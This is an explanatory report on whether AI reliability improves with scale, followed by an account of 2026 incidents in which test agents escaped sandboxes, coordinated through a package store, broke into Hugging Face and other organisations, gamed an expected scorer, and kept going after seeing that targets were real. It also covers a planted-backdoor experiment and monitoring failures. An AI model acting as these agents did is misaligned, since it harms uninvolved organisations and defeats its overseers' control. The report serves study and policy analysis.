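The best-known early study is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. They tested three model families, including OpenAI's GPT series, on five kinds of task, such as addition, anagrams, geography and science questions. They classed each response as correct, wrong or avoidant (the model declined to answer or dodged the question).

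Larger models, and models trained more to follow instructions, answered more questions correctly. They also avoided fewer questions, and often gave wrong answers to ones an older model would have avoided. Even the best models failed some easy questions, so users couldn't find a difficulty level below which they could safely trust the answers.

Whether this makes the newer models less reliable depends on what we count. Suppose an old model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and leaves 40 unanswered. Its successor answers 70 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and leaves 5 unanswered. The successor gives more wrong answers in total, and a much larger share of its failures are wrong answers rather than unanswered questions. But when it does give an answer, that answer is somewhat less likely to be wrong (26%, compared with 33% for the old model).

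The newest model in the study was GPT-4, from 2023, and the trend has since reversed in at least one case. In Artificial Analysis's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much more likely than its predecessor to decline questions it couldn't answer correctly.

### Running the same task five times

The most thorough study of commercial agents comes from the Princeton group that proposed the consistency measure (2p − 1)². Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

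Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made some of the agents' tool calls fail. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced, although they were more accurate.

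The tracker's scores for the least and most accurate agents, averaged over both benchmarks, show where the gains came from. All scores except accuracy range from 0 to 1.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.57 | 0.54 |

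Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and about four-fifths of the difference between these two agents comes from predictability. That difference overstates the progress, because an agent's predictability score can rise just because it succeeds more often. The score is one minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always claimed to be 90% confident would score about 0.32 if it were right 16.7% of the time and 0.83 if it were right 80% of the time. It could therefore improve as much as the agents in the table without getting any better at judging when it will fail.

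The last row avoids this problem. It gives the probability that an agent's confidence was higher on a task it completed than on one it failed, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, slightly below the least accurate one. Some other agents scored higher, up to 0.75, but the most accurate agent's confidence would give a user almost no help in deciding which results to check.

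Some of the most consistent agents were usually wrong. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, the three agents with the highest overall consistency answered 20% to 35% of the questions correctly. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, succeeded 20.5% of the time but scored 0.76 for giving the same outcome on each run, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page.

This affects the study's finding that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. That may be true, but a small model that can't do most of the tasks will also look consistent. The finding is better evidence that scaling hasn't removed inconsistency than that scaling causes it.

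The first version of the study also had an error in its consistency formula, which gave an agent 0 on any task where its five runs didn't all agree. An agent that succeeded in four of the five runs should have scored 0.36. The group corrected this and added newer models, and its main conclusion stayed the same.

Size did help with some things. Larger models were generally more robust, their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, and they broke fewer rules. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but some did much worse when the researchers merely reworded the request. This was a bigger problem on GAIA than on τ-bench, where there are fewer ways to go wrong. An agent that misreads a GAIA question may start the wrong search and build on what it finds.

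The newest models also broke the airline's rules less often, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. According to Arachne Mag's essay *AI's Reliability Gap*, the study's charts show violations of medium or high severity on 6% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 12% for Opus 4.7. These percentages are uncertain because an older AI model judged what counted as a violation.

The Princeton study covers models that were at or near the frontier in spring 2026, but not Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which later made the large gains on ARC-AGI-3. It used one harness for each of its two benchmarks, and neither harness was a commercial product such as Claude Code. It compares successive releases, so its results reflect every method companies used to improve their models, not only scaling.

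### Ten versions of one request

A study of simpler tasks gives a more favourable picture of progress. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as "at least 400 words". They wrote variations of each request that changed only the wording, added a harmless extra instruction, or altered a detail, for example by asking for around 450 words. Their measure, reliable@10, is the share of requests for which a model satisfies all ten versions.

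GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models tested. It met the requirements of 95.9% of the original requests, but its reliable@10 score was about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%. In roughly one case out of five, then, it failed at least one of ten very similar requests.

If GPT-5 had failed at random 4.1% of the time, it would have passed all ten versions in about 66% of cases. Its actual score was higher, so its failures were concentrated in certain cases. Concentrated failures are somewhat easier to deal with because a developer can look for what those cases have in common.

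The relative drop was 54.7% for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model. So from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, success on all ten versions grew proportionally more than success on the original requests. This is the opposite of what the Princeton group found, but the tasks are very different. A request for a 400-word blog post takes one response, while an agent that rebooks a flight has to get a series of actions right.

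More accurate models still weren't always more reliable. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, ranked 17th in accuracy on the original requests but 7th on reliable@10. In a smaller experiment with the open model Qwen3-8B, changing a word limit from 600 to 610 could turn successes into failures.

Dong and colleagues also tried several ways to improve reliability. The best was to generate many responses and reject the bad ones, which let Qwen3-4B beat Llama-3.3-70B, a model more than 17 times its size. Using more computing power when answering therefore improved reliability more than using a much larger network. However, word counts and formats are easy to check, so this doesn't show that the method would work as well for medical advice.

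### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The title of Chakrabarti's (2026) paper, *Reliability Scales Inversely*, contradicts the case for scaling. He studied open models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. He checked each claim in the models' long factual answers and recorded where it appeared. Larger models made fewer false claims at the start of an answer, but their error rate rose by a larger percentage than smaller models' did as the answer went on.

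On LongFact++, a set of factual questions, the smallest Qwen3 model began with an error rate of 63.0%, which rose by 13.9% during an answer. The largest began at 11.1%, and its rate rose by 152.8%. Results on FActScore, a test that uses biographies, followed the same pattern. These increases imply final error rates on LongFact++ of about 72% for the smallest model and 28% for the largest, which give a different impression from the paper's title.

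| | Errors at the start | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact++, 0.6 billion parameters | 63.0% | 72% |
| LongFact++, 32 billion parameters | 11.1% | 28% |
| FActScore, 0.6 billion parameters | 97.0% | 99% |
| FActScore, 32 billion parameters | 13.8% | 45% |

The larger model was more accurate at the end of its answers than the smaller one was at the start. A model that begins with 97% of its claims false has almost no room to get worse, so its small percentage increase doesn't show that it is reliable. The pattern was also uneven. On LongFact++, for example, the increase was smaller for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than for the 8-billion-parameter one.

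In Chakrabarti's data, the larger models' accuracy did fall more over the course of a response. On LongFact++, the error rate rose by about 17 percentage points for the largest Qwen3 model and by 9 for the smallest. A reader who checked the first few claims and found them correct would trust the rest too much.

He argues that the model adds to its own mistakes. If it writes that a scientist studied in Vienna when she didn't, that sentence becomes part of the text it is continuing, and it may go on to invent a Viennese supervisor. Across the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a mistake made more difference to what followed as the models grew. In the smallest, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, and in the largest it was 1.71 times as likely. But the chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% to 29%. Multiplying these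 figures gives the chance of a false claim after another false one, which fell from about 80% to 50%, so larger models were more accurate even after a mistake.

To test this explanation, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust word probabilities where the two models disagreed in a particular way. This removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. The result supports his explanation, but a developer of the strongest available model has no stronger model to use.

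He also tested a common warning sign called semantic entropy, which is high when a model's repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. The signal was about 30% weaker for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first one in a run, because the model's answers varied less once it had made the first false claim.

None of these models was near the frontier in 2026. The study shows that errors within an answer aren't independent, but it can't show how quickly a frontier model's answers get worse.

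### The cost of correcting a larger model

Developers don't release a model straight after pre-training. They first try to correct its faults, so it matters whether this gets easier or harder with size. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how much correction a model needs to reach a fixed standard, using the formula

B = aN^α

B is the amount of correction, N is the size of the model and α is a constant. If α is below 1, the amount of correction grows more slowly than the model. If α is above 1, it grows faster, and correction uses an increasing share of a budget that grows in proportion to model size.

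He preregistered the study by publishing his methods and criteria before he collected the results. This makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most interesting answer afterwards. He trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a 144-fold range, using the same method at every size.

For false answers, α was −0.05, so the largest model needed about 20% less computing power to correct than the smallest. For risky inclinations the models expressed when forced to choose between two answers, α was 0.48. The largest model needed about 11 times as much correction as the smallest, but only about a thirteenth as much relative to its size. Both results held in a second model family, Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters.

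Two other results were inconclusive. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, had an α of 0.89, which was too uncertain to classify. Canale also planted a backdoor in the models, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Training removed it quickly when he used his knowledge of the trigger, but when he didn't, it survived at four of the five model sizes. Larger budgets may therefore do little to remove a fault that nobody has found.

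These measurements weaken the claim that every fault gets harder to fix as models grow. They don't show that correction will continue to take little work, because the slopes rose towards 1 among the larger models. Canale also proves that if the total work is a sum of several such curves, measurements on small models will underestimate how fast it grows in large ones. Much of the good result on truthfulness came from larger models giving fewer false answers to begin with. Canale used a light form of training and simple two-choice tests, and makes no claim about frontier models.

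His review of earlier research shows why reliability may not follow a single trend as models grow. In one pair of vision models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, one type of error fell from 27.5% to 4.7% as size increased, while a form of sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. A developer could truthfully call the larger model better or worse, depending on which result it published.

### How errors compound over a long task

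Small error rates compound over long tasks, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps will do lasting damage, and it will finish the task about 90% of the time. But if one mistake makes the next more likely, as in Chakrabarti's long answers, a small slip may ruin the rest of the task.

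Errors can also become more common as the task goes on, because the agent has more material to keep track of. Arachne Mag cites a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 96% of the time with 8,000 tokens of material but 14.7% of the time with 256,000.

A person can keep errors from building up by checking the work regularly. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake. If someone then corrects any errors, the agent has the same chance of completing the next ten. Companies seem to use agents this way. A survey cited by Arachne Mag found that 68% of agents in commercial use take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes.

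The same arithmetic applies to repeated tasks. On TaxBench, a benchmark built from real clients' tax questions, GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded about 78% of the time on a single attempt but only about 29% of the time on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and every attempt independent, the second figure would be 0.78^5, or about 29%. Real questions vary in difficulty, which would raise that figure, so the reported 29% may be a calculation rather than a measurement.

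The banking tasks in τ-bench showed a different pattern. The best model succeeded in about 37% of single attempts and completed 21% of the tasks in all four attempts. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would be about 2%. The model must have had a set of tasks it could do almost every time, so a bank that could identify those tasks could use a fairly weak agent for them.

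### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

To estimate a model's time horizons, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took. The horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes 50% and 80%, so they measure the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs.

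Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for these curves in 2025. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate will then fall like the amount of a radioactive substance, halving over each equal stretch of time. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon of h,

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Under this model, the success rate is 80% when t is 0.32h, so the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours could manage tasks of only about four minutes with a 99% success rate.

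METR's late-2025 estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 don't fit this pattern. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, or 0.32 times as long. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, or 0.09 times as long. Opus 4.5 failed more short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, given how well it did on long ones.

One possible reason is that the agent couldn't do some tasks, however short. If it could never do 16% of the tasks and had a constant failure rate on the rest, the ratio would be almost exactly 0.09. Its owner could then learn not to give it those tasks, as with the imaginary System A, which always fails the same 20 tasks. But an agent that fails unpredictably at short tasks of every kind could have the same ratio. The horizon averages over tasks and attempts, so it can't be used to tell these two cases apart.

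Both horizons have grown, though not always at the same rate. Opus 4.5 roughly doubled the best 50% horizon in Bengio and colleagues' report but added only about two minutes to the best 80% horizon. The headline 50% figure therefore made the advance look large, even though the length of task that a model could do fairly dependably had hardly changed.

That comparison covers only a few months, and METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was very imprecise. The 95% interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over 20 hours. Newer models have longer horizons at both success rates. They are also harder to measure, partly because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them and because some models cheat, which makes their attempts hard to score.

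### Fewer errors, and few enough

The evidence supports different answers to three questions: whether errors fall as AI systems scale, whether they fall as fast as capability rises, and whether they fall fast enough for the work people give the systems.

Errors fall on most measures as models get bigger. The clearest exceptions are whether an agent gives the same result each time and whether it can tell its successes from its failures, the two measures that matter most to someone deciding which results to check. Scaling reduces failures but doesn't eliminate them, so Marcus's third premise, that making a model bigger does not remove its failures, is right only if "remove" means eliminate.

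Whether reliability keeps pace with capability depends on the task and the measure. In the Princeton data, the most accurate agent failed about a quarter as often as the least accurate one, but its shortfall from perfect reliability was still about half the other agent's. Reliability lagged behind capability by this measure, but it caught up on Dong and colleagues' short requests.

The Princeton researchers themselves give reasons to doubt that the lag will last. In *New Paper*, an essay about the first version of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan calculate that extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect a straight line, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. If each of those steps took two years, an agent 90% reliable today would need four years to reach 99.9%. Nobody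 has measured how long such steps take for AI agents.

They also accept that unpredictable failures would not matter if they were rare enough. For agents that work alone where mistakes are serious, they put the necessary success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they don't think agents based on language models are on course to reach it. These thresholds are the researchers' judgement, and the right figure depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can reverse it.

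Ordinary work may also be harder than the tests, because people leave things out of their instructions. Arachne Mag describes a benchmark that removes information an agent needs and gives it a simulated user to ask. When the benchmark was first published, models completed about 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to notice that something was missing. A patient who asks a chatbot about two medicines and forgets to mention a third also depends on it to notice that information is missing.

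A lawyer who reads every draft may find an assistant useful even if it gets one draft in ten wrong. If an airline let an agent issue 10,000 refunds a day without supervision, a 99.9% success rate would still mean about ten wrong refunds every day. The airline could probably accept that if the mistakes were small and customers could get them corrected, but not if the agent sometimes emptied an account.

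## What the 2026 incidents show about developers' own safeguards

In the summer of 2026, agents in several tests run by AI developers attacked organisations unconnected to the tests. Customers soon tell an airline about wrong refunds, but there may be no customer to complain when an agent misbehaves in a developer's own tests. The public then depends on the developer to notice, stop the agent and report what happened.

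### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an AI agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must exploit the weakness to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI also switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks, to see what the models could do without them.

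Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution, but the agents rarely gave up on them. ExploitGym's developers put the share of such tasks at 30% to 40%, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks.

In a technical report that August, OpenAI described signs of trouble going back to the spring. On 8 May, an agent in training tried to break out of its environment to get online files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. Agents then began leaving each other messages in a shared internal store of software packages. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and at about that time an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

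On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. Staff closed the routes they knew about and restarted cyber testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

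Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face caught the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own systems. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

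OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, and three researchers spent six days at its offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents took charge and assigned work to others. When an experiment was likely to ruin the task of the agent running it, they recruited agents that had little computing budget left.

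OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR concluded that most of them were mainly trying to find out how the test would be marked. Within hours of setting up their main message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked another company largely to get around this check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

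Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, which contradicts Fortune's suggestion in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would have meant manipulating a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

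### Anthropic, Medicare and the UK institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest were from April.

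Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environments. When the models reached real companies, they at first mistook them for part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one at a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

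Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything and might never have found out without Anthropic's review. The company later paused some training and reorganised its safety work, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

In another case, OpenAI's agents gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August, the same month it published its long report on Hugging Face, but did not tell the Australian government until September.

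The fourth case happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Country News reports that developers give it access under voluntary agreements. From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran two cybersecurity challenges a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

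The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI also saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not anticipated anything so severe. On 28 July, staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems, ended the tests, cut off access to the models and briefed the authorities, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

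OpenAI had another escape after it strengthened its barriers. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run.

| Case | When | Who noticed | How long until others knew | What followed |
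|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face learned the source after 9 days, the public after 10 | OpenAI stopped the tests and shut down the main model |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in July | About three months in the earliest case | Anthropic halted cyber tests and some training |
| OpenAI agents access a Medicare portal | June | OpenAI knew in August | Two to four months | OpenAI reported it to the Australian government |
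| AISI's tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models | 25–28 July | AISI, on 28 July | Authorities the same day, the public by 5 August | AISI ended the tests and cut off the models |
| OpenAI agent leaves a training run | 20 September | OpenAI | Public by 25 September | OpenAI paused work on its most capable models |

### What a regulator could have changed

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI would probably have discovered the attack anyway, since it found the stolen credentials while investigating something else, but only a week after the attack had ended.

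OpenAI's monitoring had worked earlier, though. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others, and OpenAI accepts that some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June staff knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended, but the test continued. Continuing it was a decision about how much risk to take, and the people who might suffer the consequences had no say.

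A regulator could have required OpenAI to stop any test after such an alert until it understood the cause. This would have delayed OpenAI somewhat, but Hugging Face would have been spared the attack if the company had then fixed the problem. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The rule is sensible, but OpenAI can relax it at any time.

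The companies also decided what the public would learn. Even the incident reports that California requires are confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic published more about their July incidents than any American law clearly required. The Medicare case is less reassuring, because a government had to wait for a private company to tell it that the government's own system had been accessed.

METR's investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation too. OpenAI set the period it covered, agreed the seven questions in advance and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. But the agreed scope excluded the escapes in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and whether its planned fixes would work. METR also acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators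 in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

METR's investigation also had practical limits. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. An investigator with legal powers would have the same trouble reading the transcripts, but could demand more time and choose its own questions. Shortly before it agreed the terms with OpenAI, METR had called for broader investigations that would also trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and assess the proposed remedies. The Decoder reported that such investigations could take weeks or months.

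### What the companies did without being told

Opponents of regulation can reply that the conditions were unusual. The developers had removed protections that their customers' systems have. After the attack, OpenAI tested its models with its products' harness and instructions and found that they tried to compromise systems outside the task less than a hundredth as often. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky commands, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did.

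If these claims are right, an ordinary customer faced a much lower risk than the incidents suggest. But they are the companies' own claims, and OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary. They also give outsiders little reassurance as long as developers keep running their newest models internally without the full protections.

AISI's experience complicates the case for government testing. Four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, AISI, a public body with no product to sell, gave agents internet access without explicitly telling them what they must not do there. A law requiring more tests of dangerous abilities would create more opportunities for such accidents unless it also set standards for the testers. AISI did, however, spot the problem within days and brief the authorities immediately.

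The companies also halted or delayed some of their own work to deal with the problem. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the attack on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. After the September escape it paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

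No law for frontier models compelled OpenAI to do any of this, and delaying a flagship product is expensive. OpenAI's response is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on bad results, but weaker evidence of how developers would behave without the threat of regulation, because the AI Kill Switch Act was already before Congress. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and no American law required the company to prove to an outsider that it had fixed the fault.

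None of the incidents caused mass harm. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The agents were trying to get information about a test and had little reason to destroy anything. One agent decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers, but kept using stolen credentials.

Luck may also have limited the damage. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but many of them, including the most important coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July. METR suspects that something outside the agents' control ended their runs, but doesn't know what. The small amount of damage is therefore poor evidence that either company could have stopped agents with a more harmful aim.

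### Failures of competence and failures of obedience

The Hugging Face attack required a great deal of skill, and the agents knew they were exceeding their task. That makes it mainly a failure of obedience, or of control. (They also made mistakes, the biggest of which was to believe in a check that OpenAI had never switched on.)

OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it, and the automatic scoring rewarded the copy. This reward made training reinforce such behaviour, and both cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during the runs that produced the main model. The agents had learned to pursue a high score, as training intended, and to treat barriers as obstacles to get around.

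Anthropic's cases were more mixed. Mythos 5 recognised early that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet was real, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. This was bad reasoning, and a more competent model might have stopped. Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. In two of them, it justified this by reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.

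Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what people intend. This fairly describes how the incidents began, because its staff and its contractor had left the connection open. It is less convincing for the runs in which Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its situation. AISI's case is harder to classify because nobody had stated the limits, although a person hired to solve a security puzzle would hardly need to be told not to attack strangers.

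A more capable model can do more damage when it acts outside its limits. The incidents give conflicting evidence on whether it is also more likely to do so.

Anthropic's newest model was the only one that stopped when it realised its target was real, and the oldest was the one that knowingly continued. Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may behave better, but cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario, which could explain the difference in behaviour.

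At OpenAI, agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. So using more computing power at the time of use, one of the three forms of scaling, seems to have made this failure more likely, at least on tasks that had no solution. Model size probably mattered less. The internal model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol but accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. But OpenAI has not published how many agents it ran on each model, so the 95% could partly reflect how often it used the internal one.

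### What a count of incidents leaves out

Anthropic counted six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, which is nearly 2,000 times as high. Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins by models it had meant to keep offline, while AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose and also counted failed attempts.

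Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate what share of the company's agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. METR could say only that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of the total if there were 20,000 agents, but 0.8% if there were 90,000.

Even the exact number would be hard to interpret, because the agents influenced each other. Of the 533 that had spent several hours on the message board, more than 90% joined the attack, most soon after one agent had found a way in. An analyst could count this as 700 failures or as one. A developer that tested agents one at a time might find that each almost never attacked anyone, and so fail to anticipate an attack by a thousand agents together.

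The number of disclosed incidents also depends on how thoroughly companies look for them. At the end of June, Anthropic had publicly disclosed no such break-ins, although the first had happened in April. A developer that never reads its old transcripts will have nothing to disclose and may look safer than one that reads them all. If a new law required reporting, the number would probably rise even if agents were behaving better.

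To compare developers fairly, a regulator would need to know how many runs each did, what the agents could access, which protections were on and how thoroughly the company searched for failures. Anthropic published much of this information about its July review. OpenAI removed some of the figures from METR's report to protect its intellectual property.

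## Whether outside testing can establish that a system is reliable

Most proposals for regulating AI rely on tests. A tester sees only a sample of what a system does, so her conclusions depend on how large the sample is and how closely it resembles real use.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a system has the same probability, p, of failing each time someone uses it, and one trial doesn't affect another. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After n clean trials, a tester can work out how high p would have to be for such a record to happen only 5% of the time:

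(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the upper limit is about 3 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and she needs about 47,000 trials in total.

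The Princeton researchers who measured agents' consistency think agents working alone on serious tasks should succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. Showing that an agent meets that standard would take 3,000 to 300,000 trials without a failure. GAIA, one of their two benchmarks, has 165 questions, so even an agent that answered all of them correctly would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 1.8%. Repeating the same questions would help less than adding new ones, because an agent that can answer a question once can often answer it again.

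Outside testers can identify a very unreliable system quickly, even if they could never certify a very reliable one. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driverless system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. At that rate, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash within 1,000 miles.

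### Why aviation doesn't rely on testing alone

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an aircraft's critical systems to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 300 years of continuous flying by a thousand aircraft.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could avoid this problem. They used a standard ten times as strict, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a whole ten-hour flight. If a system just met that standard, testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

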